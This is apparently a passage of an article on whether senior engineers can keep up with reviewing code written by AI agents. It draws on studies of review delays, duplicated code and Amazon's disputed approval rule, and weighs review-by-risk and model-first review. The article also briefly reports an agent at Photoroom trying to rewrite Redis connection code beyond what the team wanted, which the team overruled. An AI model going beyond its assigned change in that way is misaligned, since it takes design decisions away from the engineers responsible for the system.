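His point about the tests is partly right. Bun 1.4, the first release in Rust, fixes 128 bugs that can be reproduced in the last Zig version, so the suite had gaps. A port that copies old bugs is no worse than the original, so it doesn't need tests that find them. But the gaps that hid old bugs can also hide new ones, as the 19 regressions showed. Passing the suite was good evidence that Bun still did what the tests covered, but much weaker evidence about the rest of its behavior.

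Sumner seems to have treated it that way. He was confident enough to merge the port but not yet to release it, and the team kept looking for faults by other means. One was fuzzing, where a program feeds software huge numbers of generated inputs to see what breaks. About 100 billion runs of Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files, led to around 15 pull requests with fixes. Some of those faults may have been in the Zig version too. *2026 W20* (2026), a third-party summary of changes to Bun from around the week of the merge, also mentions a serious memory fault that the team fixed while adding another checking tool.

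The Rust version was also tested in real use when Claude Code switched to it on 17 June, and Sumner says barely anyone noticed. In July, Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim that the port was already in wide use. However, the count of 19 covers only faults found by early July, before the general release of Bun 1.4.

According to Bun, the team also added 1,517 tests with that release to the set it runs on every change. They come from Node.js, an older program for running JavaScript. Because the expected results come from a different project, these tests can catch mistakes that Bun's developers and agents might have made in both the code and their own tests.

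## Can senior reviewers keep up, and what do they miss?

A reviewer has to find whatever the tests miss, and reviewing time is limited. Suppose three senior engineers each spend two hours a day on review and need half an hour per change. They can review 12 changes a day. The team produced 10 a day before it used agents and now produces 15, so the backlog grows by 3 a day. After 20 working days, 60 changes are waiting, and a new one waits five days for review.

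In general, if *a* changes arrive each day and the team can review only *c*, the backlog after *t* days is

(*a* − *c*)*t*,

which has no upper limit. The team in the example can stop the growth by cutting each review to 24 minutes, finding another hour and a half of reviewing time a day, or submitting no more than 12 changes a day. If nobody decides which, reviewers will probably start to skim and authors will abandon some of their changes.

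Delays start before the team reaches its limit, because changes arrive unevenly and some take longer to read. In the simplest queueing model, which treats the team as a single reviewer, a change spends an average of 1/(*c* − *a*) days waiting and in review, where *c* is the number of changes the team can review per day and *a* is the number submitted per day. With a capacity of 12, that is half a day at 10 changes a day, one day at 11 and two days at 11.5. A 15% rise in submissions therefore quadruples the average time, even though submissions are still below capacity.

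### Slower merging at 700 firms

Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard found that firms using agents wrote about 30% more code but did not complete significantly more software. Their data came from Jellyfish, a company that measures the work of engineering teams. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, the data covers 300 million events, such as commits and pull requests, from more than 700 firms between 2021 and March 2026.

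According to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard*, Chen and Stratton used direct measurements of AI use and activity on GitHub to work out when each firm began using agents. They separately dated the adoption of assistants, which complete code that a person is writing. They then applied difference-in-differences. For example, if merging slowed by four days at firms that had just adopted agents, and by half a day over the same months at firms whose use hadn't changed, they would attribute three and a half days of the slowdown to the agents.

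This removes trends that affect every firm, but firms choose when to adopt agents. If many did so just as they started a difficult project, the estimated effect of the agents would include some delays caused by the project.

The main results were:

| Measure | Change after firms adopted agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% |
| Commits | +20% |
| Pull requests | +23% |
| Time from submission to merge | +49% |
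| Share of pull requests sent back for changes | Nearly doubled |
| Comments per pull request | +35% |
| Share of employees who review code | +14% |
| Completed tasks and features | No statistically significant change |

TechRadar reported that review time rose 49%, from about 7 days to 10.5. Those days include waiting, discussion and rework, so reviewers didn't spend three and a half more days reading.

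The delay alone can't explain why firms completed no more work. If every change merges 3.5 days later, a firm loses 3.5 days of output once, about 1% of a year's work. After that, it merges as many changes a month as it submits. Review could hold output down permanently only if the backlog kept growing or people abandoned the extra changes.

Each finished task may also take more pull requests than before. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a finding from Faros AI, another company that sells engineering analytics, that teams with high AI adoption merged 98% more pull requests but completed only 21% more tasks. That is about 64% more pull requests per task. Review time at those teams was 91% longer.

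The limit may also lie outside coding and review. In a post on an earlier version of the Harvard paper, Jellyfish suggests that many teams wait mainly for requirements, design decisions and coordination with other teams. It adds that engineers may spend the time they save on extra testing or old problems, work that wouldn't count as new features.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, also found that gains shrink between writing code and releasing software. It estimates that successive generations of AI tools raised commits by a cumulative 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and releases by 30%. A 30% gain in releases would still be large, and Chen and Stratton's result, which isn't statistically significant, doesn't rule out a modest gain.

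### Too many changes, or weaker drafts?

Reviewers could have slowed down because they had more changes to read or because the changes needed more correction. The number of pull requests per reviewer rose by only about 8%, since firms had 23% more pull requests and a 14% larger share of staff reviewing them, and Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment. That increase could still cause long delays at a team that was already near its limit. In the queueing model above, raising submissions by 8%, from 11 a day to 11.9, lengthens the average time from one day to ten.

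Reviewers sent back nearly twice the share of changes, probably because the drafts were weaker. They may also have become stricter because they knew an agent had written the code. The higher volume doesn't explain the increase, since a reviewer who is only short of time has a reason to send back fewer changes. Larger pull requests don't explain it either, since 30% more lines in 23% more pull requests makes each one only about 6% longer.

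The rise in comments is less convincing evidence of weaker drafts. By March 2026, AI reviewers were writing 23.3% of review comments. If the 35% increase includes AI comments, and AI reviewers wrote none before, people wrote only about 4% more comments per pull request (1.35 × 0.767 = 1.04). But according to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026), human reviewers sent back the changes in question, so automated reviewers probably don't account for that increase.

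Another figure on AI reviewers is 10.8%, but press accounts disagree about what it measures. Infobae reports it as the share of pull requests in which AI agents took part, UA.News as the share of merge requests they were responsible for, and *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code* as the share of reviews they carried out. On any of these readings, people did most of the reviewing.

Weak drafts also add to the number of reviews, because a change that goes back to its author has to be reviewed again. If reviewers return a share *r* of changes at every attempt, each change needs an average of 1/(1 − *r*) reviews. If *r* doubles from 10% to 20%, each change needs 12.5% more reviews, and with 23% more pull requests, the total number of reviews rises by 38%.

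Draft quality depends heavily on the agent. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared how often changes from five coding agents were reverted. Relative to the same baseline, the odds of a revert were half as high for the best agent and 31% higher for the worst. The agents may have had different kinds of task, so these figures don't reliably rank them. Still, a firm could get too many changes to review from one agent and weak drafts from another.

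Adding reviewers would help if the team lacks time to read the code, but if the drafts are weak, better tickets and checks before submission would probably help more. Chen and Stratton expect the bottleneck to shrink if AI-written code improves enough to need less manual review, but their data don't show this yet.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a mid-sized software company that seems to have avoided the problem. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set engineers a goal of doubling their merged pull requests within twelve months. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2.

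AI probably caused only part of this increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI tools, and subtracted the change among coworkers over the same months. Their main estimate is a 46% rise in output per developer. The gain was about 12% when a developer started using AI, and it grew over the following months. Two other statistical methods put the average gain at about 14% and 18%, but neither was statistically significant at the 5% level.

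The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of features and bug fixes rose faster than the total, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

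The percentages understate how much went unread. The table applies them to 100 pull requests before the increase and the corresponding 310 afterwards:

| Human review | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled. Such approvals aren't necessarily careless, since a four-line fix may need no comment.

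Having people review fewer changes also restored the company's speed. At the worst point in 2025, one in ten merged changes took more than about 66 hours from first commit to merge, and this figure fell in 2026 as more changes skipped human review. Changes that people commented on recovered only partly. One in ten of those took more than 63 hours before the increase, more than 114 at the peak and still more than about 73 in 2026.

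### What the flat revert rate shows

The company's usual measures of quality changed little. The share of pull requests that merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues consider a slight drift, although the share that didn't merge rose by two thirds. The share that reverted earlier changes fell slightly. After merging an AI-written change, developers were more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week, but the likelihood that they would open a new feature rose by almost as much. They seem to have been busier in general, without doing an unusual amount of repair work.

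This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But the merge rate is a weak measure of quality once reviewers have become more lenient, and the researchers warn that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that has become harder to maintain. Customers are also affected by the total number of faults, which triples when the volume triples, even if the fault rate stays constant.

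He and colleagues found less evidence of weak drafts than Chen and Stratton did. They compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review and received about 9% more comments, but didn't go through more rounds of revision. The company decided which pull requests to label as AI-written, and its developers may have used AI for safer changes, so the comparison can't settle whether AI-written drafts are weaker.

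### Why both results can be true

The two studies measured different kinds of output. He and colleagues counted pull requests, which also rose in the Harvard data. Chen and Stratton's flat result was for completed tasks and features, which He and colleagues couldn't count because they had no data from the company's issue tracker. The company may have doubled its pull requests while delivering far less than twice as many features.

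The company also used AI unusually heavily. Its developers could use the tools without limit, and by April 2026 it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written. He and colleagues say their estimates are better read as an upper limit than as an industry average. The Harvard figures are averages over hundreds of firms, many of which were still working out how to use agents.

The biggest difference may be in how the companies reviewed code. At the Harvard firms, people still wrote more than three quarters of the review comments, and merging slowed down. The company in He's study merged about a third of its pull requests without human review, and its overall speed recovered. Other firms could presumably do the same, but neither study shows how many faults would then reach customers.

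Pull requests from heavy users of agents in open-source AI projects also get little human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and the review rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The rate fell below 30% for the heaviest users, whom the paper calls fleet operators.

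Agents can't account for all of that shortfall, because reviewers had examined only about half of the same group's pull requests in early 2024, before these agents were in use. The 8.1-point gap also disappears after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people account for most of it.

### Changes that wait for an owner

The 2026 data from LinearB, which sells tools for managing software teams, cover 2.7 million pull requests from 253 organisations. In these data, agents' changes waited more than five times as long for review as other changes did, according to ETN, a Finnish trade publication.

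Agents' pull requests were also less likely to merge within 30 days. At the best-performing organisations, 79% did, compared with 92% of those written by people. At weaker organisations, only 37% of agents' pull requests did, which LinearB compares with 81% for all pull requests at organisations of the same rank. The gap is 44 points at the weaker organisations and 13 at the best, so the agents' abilities are unlikely to be the whole cause.

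A study by He and colleagues found a much smaller delay than LinearB did. When they adjusted for author, month and size, AI-written changes at their company waited only about 15% longer for a first human review. LinearB's comparison may not adjust for such differences, and its agents may have received more experimental tasks.

Ownership could also explain some of the difference. A developer can press colleagues to review their pull request, but one that an agent opens by itself may have nobody to do this. ETN describes missing ownership as a central problem. This explanation is plausible, although LinearB benefits from it because the company sells a product that gives agents ownership information. In dotnet/runtime, 112 of Copilot's pull requests expired without a review. Practitioners surveyed in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) proposed routing AI-written changes to an owner, among other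 safeguards.

### Code that repeats what is already there

Duplicated code is one of the harder problems to notice when reviewing an agent's change. A pull request shows the lines that changed, but the existing function that does the same job may be in a file the reviewer never opens. Tests won't reveal the duplicate, though an experienced engineer might remember the existing function.

*More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure this duplication in 617 pull requests to crewAI, an open-source toolkit for building AI agents. Ordinary duplicate finders look for matching text, but an agent usually writes the same logic differently, so the researchers used a model to convert every function into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the code does. Functions that do similar things should have vectors that point in similar directions, and so a similarity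 close to 1.

For each pull request, they compared every function it added with every function already in the repository and kept the highest similarity:

redundancy score = max similarity(*f*, *g*), over all new functions *f* and existing functions *g*.

If a change adds three functions whose closest matches score 0.20, 0.35 and 0.90, its redundancy score is 0.90. The researchers used the highest score because one badly duplicated function is enough to cause trouble later. They also used a tool to exclude functions that had only been moved or renamed.

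The average score was 0.2867 for agents, 1.87 times the average of 0.1532 for people. Simpler measures differed little between the two groups. For example, agents added an average of 23.8 lines of code, and people added 23.0.

The 1.87 ratio compares average scores, not how often agents and humans duplicate code. It could reflect more duplication by agents, a greater tendency to add functions, or both, because Huang and colleagues don't report how they scored changes without new functions. Both averages are low for a score based on the closest match in an entire repository, so many pull requests may have scored zero, perhaps because they added no functions. Suppose 40% of the agents' changes and 21% of the human ones added a function, these changes scored 0.72 on average in both groups, and the rest scored zero. The overall averages would be 0.29 and 0.15, almost exactly the published figures,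 even though the agents' new functions were no more redundant than the human ones.

The redundancy result also comes from a single repository and combines all the agents. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* criticizes earlier work on the same collection of pull requests for treating agents as one group, and the wide range of revert odds in *Not All Agents Are Equal* suggests that doing so can hide large differences between them.

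### Friendly comments and missed duplicates

Huang and colleagues also studied reviewers' reactions in 3,858 pull requests from popular Python projects. They removed comments by bots and had a language model classify the emotion in the rest. Most comments were neutral. Comments on agents' changes were more often neutral, joyful or sad than comments on human changes, and less often angry, disgusted, fearful or surprised.

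The researchers find this mild reaction at odds with the redundancy. They suggest that because agents' code looks plausible and works, reviewers become less vigilant and don't check whether it repeats existing logic. That could well be true, but tone is weak evidence for it. A reviewer can politely ask an agent to delete a duplicate function, and may see little point in being angry with software. The model that classified the comments was trained on general English, so it may have misread technical remarks.

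The study measured redundancy in crewAI and emotion across all the Python projects, but it didn't check whether reviewers of the most redundant changes had mentioned the duplication. Reading the comments on the most redundant crewAI pull requests and counting how many mention it would be a much more direct test of what reviewers miss.

### How many faults do reviewers find?

None of these studies measures the share of faults that reviewers catch in agent-written code. They record whether a person reviewed a change, how long it took, what the comments were like and whether the team later reverted it. A company whose reviewers catch 80% of the faults could look the same on all these measures as one whose reviewers catch 30%.

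Reviewers' verdicts aren't fully reliable. In METR's study, maintainers accepted only 68% of human patches that their own projects had already merged. Some of the rejections may have been correct and the original merges mistaken, but the two decisions can't both have been right by the same standard.

In a controlled test, researchers would plant known faults in agent-written changes and count the faults that reviewers find. They would also have to include correct changes, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score. They could label the same changes as an agent's work for some reviewers and a colleague's for others, to learn whether the label affects the reviewers' judgement. They should also vary the time allowed per change, because a detection rate measured without time pressure is weak evidence of how many faults someone would find with twice the usual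 number of pull requests.

A team can make a rough estimate without planting anything, by having two engineers review the same changes independently. If one finds *n*₁ faults, the other finds *n*₂, and *m* of them are the same, the estimated total is

*N* = *n*₁*n*₂/*m*.

Suppose one engineer finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The first engineer found 6 of the second's 10, or 60%. If the first engineer also found 60% of all the faults, those 12 imply a total of 20. Together the two engineers found 16, so about 4 remain.

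The formula assumes that every fault is equally easy to find and that the reviewers don't share blind spots. Duplicated code breaks both assumptions, because two engineers who have never seen the existing function will both miss the copy. The formula therefore probably underestimates the number of missed faults. Having two people read every change would double a review load the team already struggles with, but a small random sample would be enough to show roughly how much gets through.

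## Which changes should a senior engineer have to approve?

When a team has more changes than its senior engineers can read, it has to decide how those engineers should spend their time. Some practitioners still want a person to review every change. Others would have people review only the risky ones, or have a model review everything first, and some would have senior engineers do more of their work before the agent writes any code.

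### A person reviews every change

Under this rule, nobody has to predict which changes are dangerous, and someone has looked at every change and can answer questions about it later. This has some value because small changes can do a lot of damage. In the invoicing example, four lines of code determined when customers had to pay.

Most teams say they still work roughly this way. In a November 2026 LeadDev survey sponsored by the code review vendor CodeRabbit (reported by Kerner), 82% of respondents said their developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges. However, 58% said they understood the code's intent but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests.

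Another objection, from a senior security engineer at Amazon, is that people become less careful when they approve things all day (Hembree, 2026, *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*). An engineer with two hours a day to approve 40 changes can give each one three minutes, whether it corrects a spelling mistake or alters how the company calculates refunds. Requiring approval for every change can therefore take time away from the changes that need it most.

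### Amazon's disputed approval rule

Amazon reportedly tried a narrower rule that applied to certain authors and tools. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the company's retail website had four high-severity incidents in a week in early March 2026. In one, customers couldn't check out or see prices for about six hours. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, reviewed the incidents at a weekly operations meeting on 10 March.

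The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon would now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* and Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages* repeated this as fact. Amazon denied it in a statement to Rogelberg (2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*) and in a post of its own. In the post, Amazon called reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools "false".

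Both sides agree that the outages happened, that the meeting discussed them, and that an AI tool played some part in one. They disagree about most of the rest:

| Question | Press reports | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Did AI contribute to the outages? | An internal document named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, until someone deleted the reference before the meeting | One incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
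| Do less experienced engineers need senior approval? | Yes, for AI-assisted changes | No |
| Did job cuts contribute? | Some engineers said the cuts left them with more urgent incidents | No |

Techzine also describes an earlier 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, after engineers let its Kiro coding tool make changes. Amazon has since attributed that outage to "user error", according to Fortune (2026).

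The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* says the temporary reset covered about 335 systems that directly affect customers, including ordering and payments. NDTV, citing Business Insider, quotes Treadwell as promising "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the retail site. The reset and Amazon's denial could both be true, because the company denied a new requirement for engineers who use AI tools, while the reset reportedly depended on which system a change affected. These reports don't resolve the disagreement over senior approval.

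Amazon says that in the one AI-related incident, an engineer followed bad advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A rule requiring senior approval for AI-written code wouldn't have applied, and a rule for AI-assisted changes would have applied only if the engineer had mentioned the tool. A rule for critical systems would have covered the change regardless of how the engineer arrived at it, as long as the system was on the list.

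The 90 days should have ended around June, but Amazon doesn't appear to have published any results. Even a sharp fall in outages would be hard to interpret. If a site averages one serious incident a week, at random, it will have a week with four or more about once a year, and the next week will usually be much better whatever the managers do.

In October, Amazon revised its guideline for software engineers. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) stresses outcomes over the choice of tools. *Amazon tells engineers to stop 'tokenmaxxing' to look productive* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the guideline calls counts of code changes and code reviews "deeply flawed" measures when disconnected from results. The same criticism would apply to counting senior approvals, since an engineer can approve more changes by reading them less carefully.

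### Reviewing according to risk

In *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You*, Danjou (2026) argues that teams should stop treating every change the same way. He runs Mergify, which sells software for merging changes automatically, so he has a commercial interest in the answer. In Mergify's main repository, each engineer opened 1.3 pull requests per working day in 2023 and was on pace for 2.7 in 2026, while the number of pull requests a reviewer could handle stayed the same.

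Danjou sorts changes roughly like this:

- A library update merges automatically if it passes CI and a security scan and its release notes raise no concerns.
- A refactoring with passing tests gets a spot check.
- A change gets a deep review if it alters behaviour, touches an interface that other code shares, or would be hard to undo.

He argues that if a team doesn't trust its tests enough to merge trivial changes, it has a testing problem rather than a review problem. He also wants reviewers to make their own comments unnecessary. For example, Go programmers stopped arguing about code layout in reviews once a program called go fmt handled it for them.

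The reasoning behind this can be put as a formula. If *p* is the chance that a change contains a serious fault, *q* the chance that the reviewer would catch it, *L* the loss it would cause and *r* the cost of the review, then a review is worthwhile when

*pqL* > *r*.

A reviewer who can't see a fault adds nothing, however serious it is, so *q* matters just as much as *p* and *L*, the two factors people usually consider when they sort changes by risk.

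The weak point is deciding which changes need senior approval. In the LeadDev survey, 68% of respondents said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny. Only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the architecture and how much would break if it was wrong. A team can sort changes by folder instead, which needs no judgement, but then a small edit to a shared rounding function might count as trivial even though the billing code uses it.

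CodeRabbit sorts its own changes by risk. Its chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most low-risk changes ship without human review. The company tracks the defects each engineer introduces, and anyone who ships risky changes without asking for a review must have a person check their changes until their record improves. Gill gave no defect figures. Most teams couldn't copy this right away, since only 22% of respondents said their organisations track defects that reach production.

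A team can check its low-risk category by having an engineer audit a random sample of the changes that merged automatically. The sample has to be fairly large. If the engineer finds no serious faults in 100 changes, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, or about 30 seriously faulty changes a month for a team with 1,000 automatic merges.

### A model reviews first

Osmani has Claude Code or Codex sort a batch of pull requests into those that look safe, those that need more work and those that are high-risk. He then spends a few minutes confirming the safe ones and most of his time on the high-risk ones. Unlike Danjou, he doesn't let anything merge automatically based on this first pass, because "you cannot page a model at 3am" and a person has to take responsibility for the merge.

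He leaves more of the work to people when a mistake could do more damage. He thinks a solo developer with no users can defensibly let AI review almost everything. For a change to payments, he wants tests, two different AI reviewers, a security check and a person who owns that system.

His best argument is that models don't get tired on the thirtieth pull request of the day. He also cites Anthropic's figures for its own review tool, which raised the share of the company's pull requests that received a substantive review from 16% to 54%. Anthropic's engineers marked fewer than 1% of the tool's findings as incorrect. That figure measures false alarms but not missed faults, so a tool could score even better by reporting only the most obvious bugs.

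In the LeadDev survey, 74% of respondents said a person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags. This catches the tool's false alarms but not the faults it misses, because those never reach the person.

The survey's 47% figure for organisations that rely on agents to review their own code is probably less drastic than it sounds, because many of these teams also have a human review the code. In the same survey, 82% of respondents said developers manually review most or all AI-generated code. If the same people answered both questions, at least 29% work where both happen (47 + 82 − 100). The overlap could be a little different because only 325 of the 377 respondents finished the survey.

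### Why shared errors weaken the check

Osmani's main worry about leaving people out altogether is that separate agents that write, review and judge code may have similar blind spots, especially if they come from the same model family. If they do, extra reviewers add much less than you would expect from their individual results.

Suppose a batch of changes contains 100 faults and each of two reviewers catches 70% of them. If they miss faults independently, 30 get past one reviewer and 9 get past both. But if 25 of the faults come from a misunderstanding that the reviewers share, both will miss those 25. Each can still catch 70 of the other 75, so their individual catch rates stay at 70% while the number of faults that get past both rises from 9 to about 25.

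A reviewer can also share the author's mistakes. An agent usually corrects the mistakes it notices before it opens a pull request, so most of those left are ones it didn't notice, and another copy of the same model may miss them too. If the agent in the invoicing example had read "one month" as thirty days, a second copy reading the same ticket might well have agreed, as might a different model or a person who didn't know the payment terms.

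A fresh copy with instructions to look for faults can still find some of them, as the Claude reviewers of the Bun port did.

Osmani gives no figure for how strongly the errors overlap. The closest evidence he cites is one engineer's comparison of four AI review tools on 146 pull requests. The tools flagged 617 different places in the code. Of these, 93.4% were flagged by only one tool, about 6% by two, and none by all four.

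Osmani takes this as an argument for using reviewers that are built differently. It may be, but the comparison measured how often reviewers make the same comments, not how often they miss the same faults. Some of the comments may have been false alarms or matters of taste, which would rarely coincide. If they were all real faults, so little agreement would suggest there were many more that none of the tools found. Osmani also doesn't mention running the same tool twice, so some of the variety may have come from chance differences between runs.

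A team could measure shared errors more directly with faults it has already found. It would collect old changes that turned out to contain faults, written by two agents built on different models, and have both models review all of them. If each model caught fewer faults in its own code than in the other's, and the other model had less difficulty with the faults it missed, shared errors would be the likely reason.

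### Engineers shape the work first

In Photoroom's *Senior Claude Reviewer Is Not a Good Use of Engineering Talent*, Marek Zaremba-Pike, the photo-editing company's head of backend, objects to making review the engineer's main job. He argues that by the time a pull request exists, someone has already decided that the feature should exist, where it belongs and which parts of the system should change to accommodate it. The reviewer can still reject the change, but doing so feels like slowing everyone down because the code is already written.

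He also considers it unfair to make engineers answer for decisions they had no chance to shape. In the workflow he proposes, an engineer decides whether a ticket is ready, what approach to take and what the agent must leave alone. The agent can draft the plan or object to it. Once the engineer has made these decisions, the agent writes the code and the engineer reviews it.

In one of his examples, an agent at Photoroom tried to rewrite the code connecting the company's web application to Redis, a data store, because the existing code didn't close its connections. The team chose instead to run each copy of the application for a shorter time. A reviewer who checked only whether the rewrite worked could have approved it without thinking of that alternative.

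Marc Brooker, a senior engineer at AWS, argued on the podcast SE Radio (2026) that teams should write an explicit specification first and use it to guide both the code and the tests, so that they depend less on reading every line. For example, a specification might say that a refund never exceeds what the customer paid, and a program can check that rule against thousands of generated invoices. Osmani describes a solo developer, Kun Chen, who has largely stopped reading the code. Chen writes detailed plans and merges about 40 pull requests a day once they pass an automated check. Osmani warns that a team with many users shouldn't copy him.

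Zaremba-Pike accepts that planning doesn't remove the need for review. Agents can implement a good plan badly, and no plan would have prevented the Bun fault that appeared only in release builds. Planning also uses the limited time of the senior engineers who do the reviews. If a senior engineer spends 20 minutes shaping each of 15 tickets a day, that takes five hours, and the team in the earlier backlog example had only six hours for review. Planning saves the team time only if it prevents enough rework, and Photoroom gives no measurements of this.

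Zaremba-Pike makes exceptions for tiny changes, prototypes, internal tools and safe experiments, so his approach needs some sorting by risk too.

### A library update, a refund fix and a 100-file cleanup

Suppose the invoicing company's agent opens three pull requests, and all three pass CI. The first updates the library that produces PDF invoices to a slightly newer version. The second changes six lines so that customers who cancel during a month get a refund for the unused days. The third removes support for an old invoice format, deleting code from 100 files.

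| Approach | Library update | Refund fix | 100-file cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews everything | Someone reads two changed lines | Someone reads six lines and the tests | Someone reads all 100 files |
| Review by risk | Merges automatically after a security scan | Deep review | Spot check |
| A model reviews first | A person glances at the model's summary and merges | Two different models, then the engineer who owns billing | A person reads the files that the model flags |
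| Engineers shape the work | Probably exempt | An engineer settles the refund rule before coding starts | An engineer decides what is obsolete, then reviews the result |

When a library update changes only a version number and a checksum, the code that could cause trouble isn't in the pull request. Suppose that one update in 500 causes a $20,000 loss, and that someone reviewing those two lines has a 5% chance of noticing the problem. The review prevents about $2 of expected loss, but ten minutes of a $90-an-hour engineer's time costs $15. Automatic merging could let in a bad version, but so could a reviewer who reads only those two lines. Trying the new version on a few customers first would probably do more good than either.

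For the refund fix, suppose there is a 5% chance of a $10,000 mistake and the reviewer would catch 60% of such mistakes. A review is then worth $300, and half an hour of the reviewer's time costs $45. Every approach involves an engineer in this fix, but all of them could still miss the same fault. For example, if a customer on a plan costing $31 a month cancels on 10 January, the refund is $21 if that day counts as used and $22 if it doesn't, and the code can implement either rule correctly. An engineer who shapes the ticket is more likely to ask which rule applies than a reviewer, who may see a plausible calculation with passing tests and never think to ask. Under the rule that the Financial Times described at Amazon, a senior engineer's own version of this fix would have needed no extra approval.

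Reading all 100 files in the cleanup would take more than three hours at two minutes each, and few people would read the ninetieth as carefully as the first. A spot check is quicker, but if 3 of the files contain a mistake, an engineer who reads 10 at random has only a 27% chance of seeing any of them. A model can read all 100, but its review may rely on the author's assumption that nobody uses the old format. The engineer can check customer records beforehand to find out whether anyone does. An ordinary program could then confirm that most of the files follow the same deletion pattern and leave the exceptions for a person to read.

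The six-line refund fix therefore needs the most senior attention, even though it isn't the largest change, because reverting it won't recover money the company has already paid out.

### Where will the next senior reviewers come from?

Each of these approaches needs people who can judge a change, and there may not be many. Danjou says that most teams trust only one or two senior engineers to review certain parts of the code. Engineers have traditionally developed that judgement partly by doing routine tickets and having colleagues correct their work. Osmani adds that teams used to learn how their system fitted together by reading each other's changes. If agents do the tickets and models do most of the reading, junior engineers may get less of both kinds of practice.

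A shortage of senior engineers would be slow to appear. Suppose a company loses two senior engineers a year, takes eight years to train a replacement, and sees 40% of its junior engineers become senior. It has to hire five juniors a year. If juniors got less practice and only 20% became senior, it would need to hire ten, but it wouldn't notice for most of a decade, because the people about to become senior had trained under the old system.

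The evidence offered for that argument so far is thin. Willison (2025) recalled taking about 15 years to get over his dislike of reading other people's code, which he called a difficult skill to develop. This is one experienced programmer's recollection, and it concerns how he felt about reading code more than how well he did it. In the LeadDev survey, only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. This result describes their current confidence and doesn't show whether anyone is losing or failing to gain a skill.

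The opposite effect is also possible. Willison said that reviewing code is most of the job with these tools, so junior engineers may start practising it years earlier than he did. We need evidence on whether that practice works as well without the experience of writing code and living with its faults.

Zaremba-Pike expects the most experienced engineers to leave the profession if their work shrinks to approving agents' changes. He has no figures for this either, but their departure would hurt a company immediately rather than after eight years.

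A team can give junior engineers practice and measure their progress by having them review changes before a senior engineer does. The junior engineer writes down what seems wrong, the senior engineer reviews the change without seeing that list, and the two compare their findings. If the junior engineer found three of the senior's ten faults in January and six of ten in December, on changes of similar difficulty, the practice is probably working. The junior engineer will sometimes also find a real fault that the senior engineer missed.
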